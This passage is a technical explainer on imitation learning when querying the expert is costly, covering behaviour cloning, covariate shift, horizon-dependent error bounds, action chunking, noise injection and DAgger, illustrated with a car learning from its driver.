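# Imitation learning when asking the expert is expensive

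## What is the problem, and what can the learner ask?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by copying an expert, instead of maximising a score that a programmer wrote. The expert is usually a person, but can be another program. The field began with self-driving vehicles. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1988) trained a small neural network on simulated road pictures to steer a test van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned in under five minutes from watching a human driver steer. Today robots learn to handle objects from human demonstrations, and developers fine-tune language models on answers that people or stronger models wrote.

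Watching the expert takes little extra effort from her, since she does what she would have done anyway. Asking her a question takes more, because she has to look at a situation that she may never have got into herself and then answer. An agent that can do both needs a way to judge how much it can learn by watching and which questions are worth her time.

### A car and its driver

Suppose a car has to learn from a woman who drives it to work every day. She has never told anyone what she values or fears on the road, and if she tried to write it down, she would leave most of it out.

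At every step the car is in some *state*, which includes its position in the lane, its speed, the distance to the vehicle in front and the wet patch ahead. It takes an *action*, here a steering angle and a pedal setting. The *dynamics* of the world (tyres, slope, other traffic) then produce the next state, partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. The driver has a policy even though she could not put it into words. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one complete drive, and its number of steps is the *horizon*, H. At ten decisions a second, a ten-minute commute has a horizon of 6,000.

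The *reward* is a number that scores each step by what the driver cares about, and the *return* adds up the rewards over the whole drive. The average return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and E averages over the chance in the traffic and in the policy itself. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, fix the scale by setting the smallest possible return at zero and the largest at R, the *return range*. R need not grow with H. If all that matters is arriving unharmed, a drive earns 1 or 0, and R is 1 however long the road. If every step in the lane earns a point, R equals H. Any statement about how badly imitation goes on long tasks depends on which of these cases one has in mind.

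A *demonstration* is a trajectory that the expert produced, recorded without rewards. For example, a car learning from a human driver gets the states she encountered and the actions she took, but not her reasons for braking.

### What the agent does not know

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) considered an agent that does not know the dynamics, the reward function, or which states are unsafe. The user knows the rewards and the unsafe states, but querying her is expensive. Reddy and colleagues wanted to learn a *reward model*, a function that predicts how the user would score a state or an action, and have it stay accurate when the agent starts from places it had not started from in training. Hsu (2019), in *A New Framework for Query Efficient Active Imitation Learning*, began with the same unknowns but wanted the agent's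 policy to match the expert's behaviour.

The driver can judge a situation when somebody shows it to her, but she can't write down a formula for her reward function. Reddy and colleagues require only that the agent can find the reward for specific inputs by asking her. A formula is easy to write for Go or StarCraft because it only has to reward winning. A formula for driving could reward progress and penalize leaving the road or braking harshly, but it would still not cover whether to cross a solid line to give a cyclist room, or how slowly to pass a school at three in the afternoon.

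Her demonstrations may not reveal what she cares about either. Reddy and colleagues illustrated this with the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a train so that it harms one person instead of several. One reward function counts the people harmed, while another forbids diverting harm onto anybody. Both lead to the same choice when one track is empty or when the current track has fewer people on it than the other. They differ only in the rare case where the current track is more crowded and the other is not empty. A year of uneventful commuting could likewise leave the car with several accounts of what she cares about that all fit the recordings.

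The expert also decides what counts as safe or unsafe. Reddy and colleagues treated this as part of the reward, in which each step is good, neutral or unsafe, and unsafe steps score lowest. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) worked with a "permitted set" of states defined only by the human expert's judgement.

As for the expense, Reddy and colleagues and Hsu both ran their experiments with simulated users, so in their results cost simply means the number of queries. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, put a price on it. One state-action pair from a demonstration costs one unit, and one state that the expert labels on request costs C units, the *cost ratio*. With N demonstrations and M such labels, the bill is

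H × N + C × M.

Twenty recorded drives of 1,000 steps each cost 20,000 units, and at C = 5, 2,000 answered questions cost another 10,000. Li and Zhang argue that C should be at least 1, meaning that one answer should cost no less than one recorded pair. Their reason is that labelling a whole drive that the car made takes H answers and ought to cost more than recording one of the driver's own. How far C exceeds 1 depends on the application and the expert. In *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), the expert can be an optimisation solver, and each query takes computing time. *When and What to Teach* (2026) studies the same problem for language-model agents that operate websites with a limited budget of expert interventions.

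### What counts as success

The learner succeeds if it does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own lights, that is, if

J(expert) − J(learner)

is small. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, call this difference the imitation gap. Suppose the driver averages 92 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the car averages 85. The gap is 7, and the car never sees any of the three numbers. Theorems in this field usually promise that the gap stays below some tolerance ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowance for unlucky data.

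It may seem odd to aim at a quantity that nobody shows the learner. Swamy and colleagues explain why it can work. Take a set of candidate reward functions that is wide enough to include the driver's real one. The gap on her real reward cannot be larger than the largest gap on any candidate:

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ the maximum, over candidates f, of (expert's average total of f − learner's average total of f).

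If the car brings the right-hand side of the bound down to zero, it does as well as the expert on whatever she values, provided the candidates cover it. If she cares about not making her passenger sick and no candidate measures motion sickness, the bound doesn't guarantee that the car will do as well as she does on that. A car that copied her policy exactly would match her on every candidate.

The gap between the expert's and the learner's average scores has three limits as a measure. First, it is relative to the expert, and Foster and colleagues stress that the expert can be any policy and need not be optimal. If the driver tailgates, a car that tailgates just as she does has a gap of zero. Second, an average can hide rare failures. If the car matches her score of 92 on ninety-nine drives but crashes and scores 0 on the hundredth, the gap is only 0.92. Third, researchers can compute the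 gap only where they know the reward, which is mostly in simulators. Kelly and colleagues, whose experiments included a real car, judged performance mainly by road departures and collisions per metre.

The difficulty of making the gap small also depends on the policy class and on whether realizability holds. The *policy class* Π is the set of policies the learner can choose from, such as all the settings of a particular neural network, and |Π| is the number of policies in it. *Realizability* is the assumption that the expert's policy is in Π. It can fail when the driver hears a siren but the car has only cameras, or when the learner is a small network copying a large one. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) describes such failure as typical of distillation, the training of a small language model on a larger one's outputs.

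*Recoverability*, written μ, is the most that a single wrong action can reduce the return if the expert acts from then on. A twitch of the wheel on a wide, empty road loses almost nothing if the expert then takes over, but on a mountain road it can lose all the remaining return. μ can lie anywhere between 0 and R. Because it is a maximum over all states and actions, one unguarded cliff on the route is enough to make it large.

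### Four kinds of question

The simplest query is "what would you do here?" The car presents a state, and the driver gives the action she would take, such as steering a little left and letting off the throttle. Hsu's abstract describes asking the user to comment on optimality or safety, but in both the algorithm and the car-racing experiment, the expert returns the best action for the state.

The driver can also give a label in place of an action. In the car-racing game that Reddy and colleagues used, the simulated user labels a step good if the car moves onto a new patch of road, unsafe if it leaves the road, and neutral if it is on a patch it has already visited. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, classifies such labels as evaluative feedback, as opposed to corrective feedback, which supplies a better action. With evaluative feedback, the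 learner has to find the better action itself, and a three-way label carries at most about 1.6 bits of information. However, people can often recognise a bad manoeuvre that they could not have corrected.

A comparison is thinner still, at most one bit. The driver sees two drives and picks the one she prefers. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model her as choosing drive A over drive B with probability

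exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))],

where r is the return and β measures how reliably her choices follow it. At β = 0 she is tossing a coin. At β = 1, a drive that is better by one point wins about 73% of the time. What the learner gets out of the answer depends heavily on the pair it shows. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot can reach its goal by crossing a rug or by going round it. The choice between the two paths reveals that the person dislikes having the rug walked on. It reveals nothing about the goal, because both paths end there.

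In a takeover, the driver intervenes without being asked. In the experiment by Kelly and colleagues, the human driver sat at an auxiliary wheel and pedals, took control by turning the wheel, and gave it back by pressing a button. The system recorded her actions as training labels only while she was in control. DAgger, the standard interactive algorithm that they modified, collects labels from an expert who is not fully in control of the vehicle. A takeover shows that the car had reached a state the driver does not permit, and how she gets out of it. It does not show what would have happened without her, and she may not have needed to intervene. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses this to distinguish interventions from corrections. Someone who corrects a finished drive has the uncorrected version on record, while after an intervention it can only be estimated.

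Jeon and colleagues treat even pressing a robot's off switch as evidence of what a person prefers. She could have let the robot carry on, so pressing the switch implies that she prefers the robot stopped where it is to whatever it was about to do. By the same reasoning, if she supervises a self-driving car for ten minutes without taking the wheel, that is weak evidence that nothing alarmed her.

*Physical AI*, a survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), distinguishes interactions by who starts them: algorithms that query labels, robots that request help and humans who take control. It notes that each route trades off coverage, safety and expert effort. A car that requests help will not ask about a danger it fails to detect, while relying on the driver to interrupt means the driver has to watch the whole time, which a price per labelled state leaves out. Li and Zhang concede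 that their pricing simplifies such cases, but in a way that could overstate the cost, since a short stretch of corrective driving may cost less than separate questions about each state in it.

### Asking, practising and watching

Swamy and colleagues sort imitation methods by whether they need access to the expert and whether they need access to the environment, such as the road when the task is driving.

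| Arrangement | Does the car drive during training? | Does it query the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive learning | Yes | Yes |
| Practice without the expert | Yes | No |
| Passive learning | No | No |

In *interactive imitation learning*, the expert answers queries about states that the learner reached or chose. In the usual loop, as Li and Zhang describe it, the learner selects a policy, runs it, observes the resulting trajectory without rewards, queries the expert about some or all of its states, and repeats with an updated policy. The states can also be synthetic. Reddy and colleagues had the user label drives generated by a learned simulator.

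In most inverse reinforcement learning, the learner can practice but cannot query the expert. It looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy to maximize that reward. The car can try its policy on the road and compare the outcome with the driver's recordings. It learns where its mistakes lead, but not what the driver would have done there. Viano and colleagues distinguish another setting, in which the learner queries the expert and also observes the true rewards. That problem is easier than ours, because our car cannot observe the driver's rewards.

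A passive learner has only the recordings. The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, supervised learning of the expert's actions from demonstrations. Pomerleau recognised early on that a human driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no example of getting back there. Once the trained network steers for itself and strays a little, it receives images unlike those in its training data. This difference between the states in the training data and the states the learned policy reaches is called *covariate shift*. Pomerleau addressed it without asking the driver anything. Software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the recorded steering direction to match. Geometry is enough to calculate the right correction for a van on a road, but not the right action for a car that has drifted towards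 a cyclist.

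## How far do demonstrations alone get the learner?

Behaviour cloning turns the recordings into an ordinary prediction problem. The learner splits every drive into pairs of a state and the action the driver took there, pools the pairs from all the drives, and searches its policy class for the policy that best predicts the actions. The best policy is the one with the lowest total *loss*, the penalty for a poor prediction. The indicator loss is 1 when the predicted action differs from the expert's and 0 otherwise. The squared loss, which Pomerleau used, is the square of the numerical difference between the two actions. The logarithmic loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. Developers also use the logarithmic loss to train language models, which predict words or parts of words instead of steering angles.

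The learner never acts during this procedure, so nothing in it guards against covariate shift.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a drive has 100 steps and each good step earns one unit of reward, so the driver earns 100. The cloned car has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and a mistake is final: the car ends up in a ditch and earns nothing from that step on. The chance that it is still on the road after t steps is 0.99^t, so its average return is

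0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63.

The car loses about 37 units. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the car would lose 100 × 0.01 = 1 unit. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the car can recover from a mistake.

Longer drives make this worse. At 200 steps, the car that can't recover loses 114 units and the one that can loses 2. The effect of length is clearer when mistakes are rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the drive from 100 to 200 steps raises the loss for the car that can't recover from 4.9 units to 18.8, nearly fourfold, because the car has twice as many chances to go wrong and twice as much to lose when it does.

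Ross and Bagnell gave the general version in 2010. Let ε be the learner's average error rate per step, measured on the states that the expert visits. As Foster and colleagues restate the result, up to a constant factor,

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ R × H × ε.

The chance of at least one mistake in H steps is at most H × ε, and a drive with a mistake loses at most R, so the expected loss is at most H × ε × R. If every step earns a point, R equals H and the bound grows with H². Ross and Bagnell also constructed a problem with three states in which the loss grows this fast, so the bound can't be improved in general.

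Under standard learning theory, the error rate ε after n demonstrations is about log(|Π|/δ)/n. The bound divides by n rather than by the n × H recorded pairs because the steps within a drive depend on one another (a hundred frames of the same straight road contain little more information than one), and in the worst case a whole drive counts as a single example. The gap is then about R × H × log(|Π|/δ)/n. If the task gives a reward at each step, R grows with H, so the learner would need a number of demonstrations that grows with the square of the horizon. This calculation was the main theoretical argument for interactive methods such as DAgger.

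### Counting drives instead of steps

Foster and colleagues showed that the calculation is too pessimistic in an important case. Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning that she always takes the same action in the same state, and that her policy is in the policy class. Then cloning with the logarithmic loss satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

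The horizon no longer appears in the formula. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 demonstrations, the gap is at most 0.14R, whether a drive has 100 steps or 6,000. The formula is more useful for seeing how the gap scales than for deciding how many drives to record. For a network with a million 16-bit parameters, log|Π| is about 11 million, and the bound guarantees a gap under 0.1R only with nearly a billion drives.

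The proof uses the probability that a drive contains any disagreement. Let one policy drive, compare its action at every state with the one the other policy would have taken, and let ρ be the probability that the two differ at least once before the end. If the expert drives and there is no disagreement, the learner would have driven identically. Only the remaining drives can add to the gap, each by at most R, so the gap is at most R × ρ.

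ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is driving. If both policies start from the same point and face the same random variation in traffic, they stay in the same states as long as they choose the same actions. The first disagreement therefore comes at the same moment in both drives, or never comes in either. The drives may be completely different afterwards, but that doesn't affect ρ. The proof gets past covariate shift because the probability of a disagreement on the learner's own drives, which nobody has recorded, equals the probability on the expert's drives, which the learner has in its data.

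It remains to show that training makes ρ small. The probability of a whole drive is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities of the world, and the transition probabilities do not depend on the policy. Minimising the summed logarithmic loss therefore picks the policy that makes the recorded drives, taken whole, most probable. A classical result on such estimates bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's drives and the expert's, which is the sum over all possible drives of

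(√probability under the learner − √probability under the expert)².

This distance is at most 2 × log(|Π|/δ)/n, and if the expert is deterministic, ρ is at most four times the distance. Multiplying the factors gives the bound.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound, which is calculated from the average error per step. Policies with the same average can behave very differently. For example, two cars might each be wrong on 1% of steps in 100-step drives. One scatters its mistakes at random, so 63% of its drives contain at least one. The other is wrong throughout one drive in a hundred and makes no mistakes in the rest. If mistakes are final, the average loss per drive is 37 units for the first car and 1 for the second. The quadratic bound is correct for scattered errors, but training is unlikely to select a policy that makes them. Such a policy matches the driver on a complete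 recorded drive with probability 0.37, and on twenty drives in a row with probability about two in a billion. Even with a million such candidates, the chance that any of them fits all twenty recordings is about 0.2%, while the driver's own policy is also a candidate and fits them perfectly.

That calculation did not use the logarithmic loss, and Foster and colleagues confirm that the indicator loss gives a bound of the same order if all candidate policies are deterministic and training reaches zero errors. If training stops short of the best fit, the shortfall can again introduce a factor of H with the indicator loss, but not with the logarithmic loss.

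### Where the horizon comes back

The size of the policy class can itself grow with the horizon. If the car uses one network at every step, log|Π| stays put as drives get longer. If it has a separate policy for step 1, step 2 and so on, log|Π| grows in proportion to H, because it has that many more things to learn. For a deterministic expert, the growth of the gap then looks like this:

| | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
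|---|---|---|
| Return range stays fixed | No growth with H | Grows with H |
| Every step earns a point | Grows with H | Grows with H² |

So the quadratic penalty remains when the learner uses a separate policy for each step, on tasks that give a reward at each step. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) summarizes the theory as showing that, for policies stored as lookup tables, the penalty is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert. But almost all practical systems share parameters across steps, so the left-hand column matters most for them.

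An expert who varies her behaviour is slower to copy. If the driver always brakes at a certain junction, one recording is enough to rule out a policy that doesn't. If she overtakes on 50% of occasions, a learner needs thousands of recordings to tell her from someone who overtakes on 51%. For such experts Foster and colleagues bound the gap, up to constants, by

√(σ² × log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R × log n × log(|Π|/δ) / n,

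where σ² measures how much the return depends on the expert's own random choices. It is never larger than R². The square root means that halving the gap can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many, and Foster and colleagues proved that this slower rate is unavoidable in general. On tasks that pay by the step, the number of demonstrations can again have to grow with H², even when the learner has only two policies to choose between. But if the driver randomises only between actions that are equally good, σ² is zero and the faster rate returns, apart from a factor of log n. Her unpredictability does no harm there, since nothing she values depends on it.

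Realizability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies learning without it, comparing the learner's error, in squared Hellinger distance, with that of the best policy it could have chosen. With the logarithmic loss, the ratio of the two errors grows at least in proportion to H, even for well-behaved classes. The ratio can be infinite if some policies give zero probability to actions the expert takes.

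Rohatgi and colleagues repaired the worst failures by smoothing the loss and adding a form of cross-validation, which reduces the factor to roughly H. The repair requires the expert's action probabilities as well as her actions, so it suits distillation better than learning from human drivers. They also proved that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can do better than order H. A different estimator keeps the factor constant, so the demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this growth, but that estimator is impractical to run. They showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can match it for a simple family of linear sequence models.

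### Four experiments on longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on tasks whose length they could vary. In each task, the expert was a trained network and the learner used the same architecture with fresh weights, so the learner could represent the expert's policy. They scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged at most 1 at every horizon.

In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure has to walk to the right by moving its joints, the gap between the expert and the learner stayed about the same as the horizon went from 50 to 500 steps. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the gap shrank slightly between 50 and 300 steps. Foster and colleagues suspect that this is because longer recordings contain more state-action pairs. Their bound treats each recording as one example, but in a favorable environment a recording can teach the learner more than one example would.

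In the other two tasks, the gap grew with the horizon, slightly in Car (between horizons of 10 and 40) and clearly in Dyck. Car is a small grid game in which a vehicle moves forward one row per step and changes lanes to avoid obstacles, earning 1 if it reaches the goal. In Dyck, a small transformer has to close a string of open brackets in the right order, and it earns 1 only if the whole string is valid.

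Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the task becoming harder. Longer bracket strings require a more complex policy, so log|Π| should rise with H even though the transformer shares its parameters across steps. To estimate this complexity, they multiplied the norms of the expert network's weight matrices and took the logarithm. The result rose with the horizon much more in Dyck than in Car. That fits the theory, but the measure is a rough proxy and the result does not rule out other causes. The explanation also narrows what "independent of the horizon" means in practice, because walking for 500 steps takes the same skill as walking for 50, while longer pieces of reasoning or code are usually harder.

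### When actions are continuous

The argument about disagreements works for brackets and joystick moves, where a learner can be exactly right, but a steering angle is a real number. If the driver steers 3.20 degrees and the car predicts 3.21, the count above treats that as a disagreement, so every drive contains one from the first step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give the example of a learner that sees n exact samples of a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. The learner can predict the function to within about 1/n, yet the probability that its prediction is exactly right can be zero. Both the 2010 bound and its revision rely on exact agreement, which the learner can't achieve here. Rounding the angles to a grid restores exact agreement, but the rounding error can then compound.

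How badly it can compound is surprising, because Simchowitz and colleagues chose conditions that look harmless. The dynamics are smooth and involve no chance, and so does the expert's policy. The system is also *exponentially stable*: if two runs start a little apart or receive slightly different actions, the effect of each difference fades by a constant factor at every step. This holds when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. Their main result then concerns learners that do not know the dynamics and return a "simple" policy, one that reacts smoothly to the current state alone and whose random noise, if any, is the same in every state. For any such learner there is a problem on which the error during execution is at least a constant times

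1.05^H × (the achievable error on the expert's states),

until it reaches a ceiling set by how smooth the policy is. At 100 steps the factor is about 130, and at 200 steps it is about 17,000. It makes no difference whether the learner uses behaviour cloning or infers a reward from the recordings, provided it gets no further contact with the expert or the environment.

The proof uses two possible worlds in which the demonstrations are identical. In each world, the expert's way of correcting errors keeps the system stable but would destabilise it in the other. The expert never deviates in the critical direction, so the demonstrations don't show which correction is right. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, since each settles by itself, but a learner that did nothing would fail to imitate the expert on the states it has seen. Any smooth policy that does imitate her there makes deviations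 grow in at least one of the two worlds. The argument requires that the learner not know the dynamics, since otherwise it could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable.

In simulations of the construction, a cloned policy's execution error rose during training while its prediction error on held-out demonstrations fell. Anyone who judged progress by the held-out error would have kept training as the policy got worse. Eventually, random actions did better than every learned policy.

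The result is worse if the dynamics can be unstable on their own. The factor becomes 2^H in systems with enough dimensions, and it applies to every method that learns from the expert's undisturbed trajectories, even if the learned policy remembers the past or behaves erratically.

These are worst cases, and not every task with continuous actions resembles them. In Walker2d, for example, the gap stayed flat up to 500 steps. The disagreement count probably doesn't explain this result, because exact agreement is so hard to reach with real-valued actions. Something about the task probably keeps small errors from growing.

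### Remedies that put no questions to the expert

A robot that uses *action chunking* predicts several actions at once and carries them out before looking again. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, chunks of four and eight actions reduced the compounding of errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking limits compounding whenever the system is stable by itself and the learner's policy is stable in the dynamics it implicitly assumes. While a chunk runs, the system's own stability shrinks the existing error, and the learner cannot react to that error with a wrong correction. If the chunks are long enough, the execution error is at most a fixed multiple of the prediction error, regardless of the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm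 of the system's constants.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot arm has to hang up a tool. Carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, but predicting a longer sequence and using only its first action helped much less. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that is unstable without control, chunking severely hurt performance.

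Stability may not be the main reason chunking helps in practice. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared chunking with *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on what the robot saw some steps earlier. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, ordinary single-step policies succeeded 69% of the time, chunked policies 89% and delayed policies 94%. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as a single-step one, so making fewer decisions cannot explain chunking's success there.

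Lazzati and colleagues offer two explanations for the benefit of acting on older observations. First, an older observation has had less time to accumulate error, so it lies closer to the states in the demonstrations. In their model, where the dynamics may pass errors on but not magnify them, this reduces the worst-case factor from 2^H to (k + 1)^(H/k) for a chunk or delay of k steps. With H = 100 and k = 10, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to about 3 × 10¹⁰, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee. Second, demonstrators tend to pause, for example when the gripper reaches a drawer handle, and a policy can infer how long the pause has lasted from an older observation but not from the current one alone.

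Delay explains only part of the advantage of chunked policies. On the tool-hanging task, single-step policies succeeded 28% of the time, delayed ones 52% and chunked ones 75%. Choosing the delay at random at every step raised the delayed policies' success rate to 72%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy also acts like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel, because it learns to predict each action from several moments.

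Robot tasks also may not be as stable as the theory of chunking requires. Zhang and colleagues argue that many are, because a low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards the commanded position. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this on twelve simulated manipulation tasks by disturbing one action, replaying the rest unchanged and tracking the deviation over the next 24 steps. The deviation clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of the states tested on any task, clearly grew in 3% to 31%, and showed no clear trend in the rest. Over the first 8 steps it grew in 40% to 85% of states, because deviations tended to rise quickly and then level off. They seldom shrank even when the policy chose a new action at every step. The steady fading assumed in the theorem was therefore uncommon, although the measurements do not show the exponential growth of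 the worst case, since deviations tended to level off.

For unstable systems, the demonstrations have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain behaviour cloning is enough if the expert can bring the system back from small disturbances and the expert's states are *well spread*, meaning roughly that they fill a region smoothly instead of following a thin line through it. The execution error then grows only in proportion to the horizon. Pomerleau's shifted camera images were an early way of spreading the data.

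Zhang and colleagues studied a more general method, noise injection. The system adds random disturbances to the expert's actions as it carries them out, but records the actions she intended. In the car, the wheel would twitch and the recording would show how the driver steers back. On HalfCheetah, a learner trained on the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones failed badly. The theory also requires some undisturbed demonstrations, because noise pushes the trajectories away from those the expert normally follows. With both kinds of data, the error bound grows only linearly with the horizon, even for systems that are unstable without control.

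When the expert is a program, it can supply the missing corrections directly. *Accelerating trajectory optimization with Sobolev-trained diffusion policies* (2026) uses demonstrations from a numerical solver, which are so close to optimal that they contain no missteps to learn from. The solver also computes feedback gains, which a human driver could not provide. These gains specify how the action should change if the state changed slightly, and the learner trains on them along with the actions.

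Noise injection works with human experts, but a driver has to control a car while the noise keeps disturbing her driving. That may be acceptable in a simulator but is hard to justify near a cyclist. Zhang and colleagues also warn that random noise may not suit very dexterous tasks. Still, on HalfCheetah it performed about as well as DAgger, even though the expert never saw what the learner did. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeated rounds of questions would add.

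## What changes when the expert comments on the learner's own states?

Noise injection shows the learner how the expert corrects random errors, but a trained policy makes different errors. For example, a car might drift right whenever low sun washes out the lane marking, and thousands of random steering changes might never reproduce that drift. A more direct method is to let the car drift and then ask the expert driver what she would have done.

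*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) turned this idea into DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Kelly and colleagues later modified.

### One round of DAgger

Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy. At every step the expert's action controls the car with probability β, and the learner's action controls it otherwise.
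2. Ask the expert for her action in every state the car visited, whoever was in control.
3. Add these state-action pairs to all the earlier ones.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection.

In the first round β is usually 1, so the car only collects demonstrations. After that β can drop to zero at once or shrink gradually. A gradual decrease keeps the data relevant, because early policies make many mistakes and, without some help from the expert, may visit states a better policy would never reach. At the end, the system keeps the policy that does best in validation.

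Suppose the car starts with twenty recorded drives in which the driver never strays more than 30 cm from the middle of her lane. On its first drive without her, the car steers too little in a long left-hand bend and drifts 80 cm to the right of the middle, heading for the kerb. The most similar states in its data show the same bend from the middle of the lane, where the driver turned the wheel 4 degrees to the left. The car also turns 4 degrees and keeps drifting. When the driver later goes through the recording, she labels this state "11 degrees left, ease off the throttle". Her demonstrations would not have contained this example, because she doesn't get into that position.

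Her answers for the whole drive add 6,000 pairs to the original 120,000. After retraining, the car gets round the bend but reaches a roundabout too fast, a new situation for her to label in the next round. Labelling every state in ten minutes of driving is a lot of work, and later methods query only some of them. Someone also has to keep the car off the kerb when it makes mistakes.

### Why repeated rounds work

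Retraining changes where the car goes, so the labels always come from the previous policy's states. Ross and colleagues handled this by treating training as a game from *online learning*. In each round, a player picks a policy and only then learns the loss function that scores it. In DAgger, the loss is how often a policy disagrees with the expert on the states that this round's policy visited, or a smoother substitute for that rate. The player's *regret* is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. With a *no-regret* algorithm, regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

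Retraining on all the data means choosing the policy that would have done best over all past rounds. This strategy is known as *follow-the-leader*, as Kakade and Sun, in *Interactive Imitation Learning*, a set of lecture slides, point out. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, the regret after N rounds is of order log N / N. When the learner drives alone, the definition of regret gives

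average error of each round's policy on its own states = error of the best single policy on all the collected states + regret.

If some policy in the class agrees with the expert on nearly all the collected states, both terms on the right become small. The average on the left is then small too, so at least one of the policies makes few errors on the states it visits itself.

### From errors to lost return

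To turn errors into lost return, imagine that the car drives the first t steps and the driver takes over for the rest. Moving the handover one step later makes no difference if both would choose the same action at that step. If they differ, it costs at most μ, the recoverability constant, because the driver is in control again immediately afterwards. Moving the handover from the start of the drive to the end takes H such changes, so

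J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ μ × H × ε,

where ε is the error rate on the learner's own states. In a 100-step drive with a 1% error rate, the loss is at most μ. If μ is as large as R, the bound is no better than the 2010 bound for cloning. The version by Ross and colleagues counts only states the learner can reach, so a cliff that the car never approaches does not spoil the guarantee.

It remains to find how fast ε falls with the number of labelled drives, n. Foster and colleagues worked this out for a finite policy class that contains a deterministic expert. A simplified version of their argument lets the candidate policies vote. For each step of the drive, the car keeps a separate list of candidates and takes the action that most of them choose. After the drive, it strikes out every candidate that disagreed with the expert's label. Each time the vote at step 50 is wrong, at least half of the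 candidates on that list go. A million candidates therefore allow at most about 20 wrong votes at step 50 over all the rounds together. With H steps, the average number of errors per drive is at most H × log₂|Π| / n. Since each costs at most μ, the gap is of order

μ × H × log|Π| / n.

Foster and colleagues use weighted votes and the logarithmic loss, which give the same order up to terms for the failure probability δ.

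DAgger's bound looked like a large improvement when the best known bound for cloning was of order R × H × log|Π|/n, because it replaces R with μ. The newer cloning bound is of order R × log|Π|/n. If the car has a separate policy for each step, DAgger's bound becomes μ × log|Π|/n, which is still better by a factor of R/μ. If the car uses the same network throughout, DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's, even when every step earns a point and μ is 1. Foster and colleagues regard the extra H in DAgger's bound for shared policies as an artefact, but removing it might require a different algorithm. This bound alone is therefore not enough to justify asking the expert questions.

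### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person supplied the steering labels, and the learner was a linear function of a small, coarse image. More demonstrations did not improve the cloned driver, because the laps were all similar and it learned nothing about recovery from them. After 15 rounds of one lap each, at about 1,000 steps per lap, DAgger produced a driver that never fell off. The theory requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to μ × H, which is far more than DAgger needed here. SMILe, an earlier method that mixes policies at random, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds, partly because of its randomness.

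In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario often got stuck against one. With DAgger, Mario learned to get unstuck and covered about 3,000 units of stages roughly 4,250 units long. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where each predicted letter helps to predict the next. Training on correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy per character, and DAgger gave 85.5%.

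### Asking what an action costs

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a road beside a cliff. Once the learner drives over the edge, the expert is easy to imitate because it also chooses "straight ahead" from then on, so a policy that drives off the cliff can have few disagreements.

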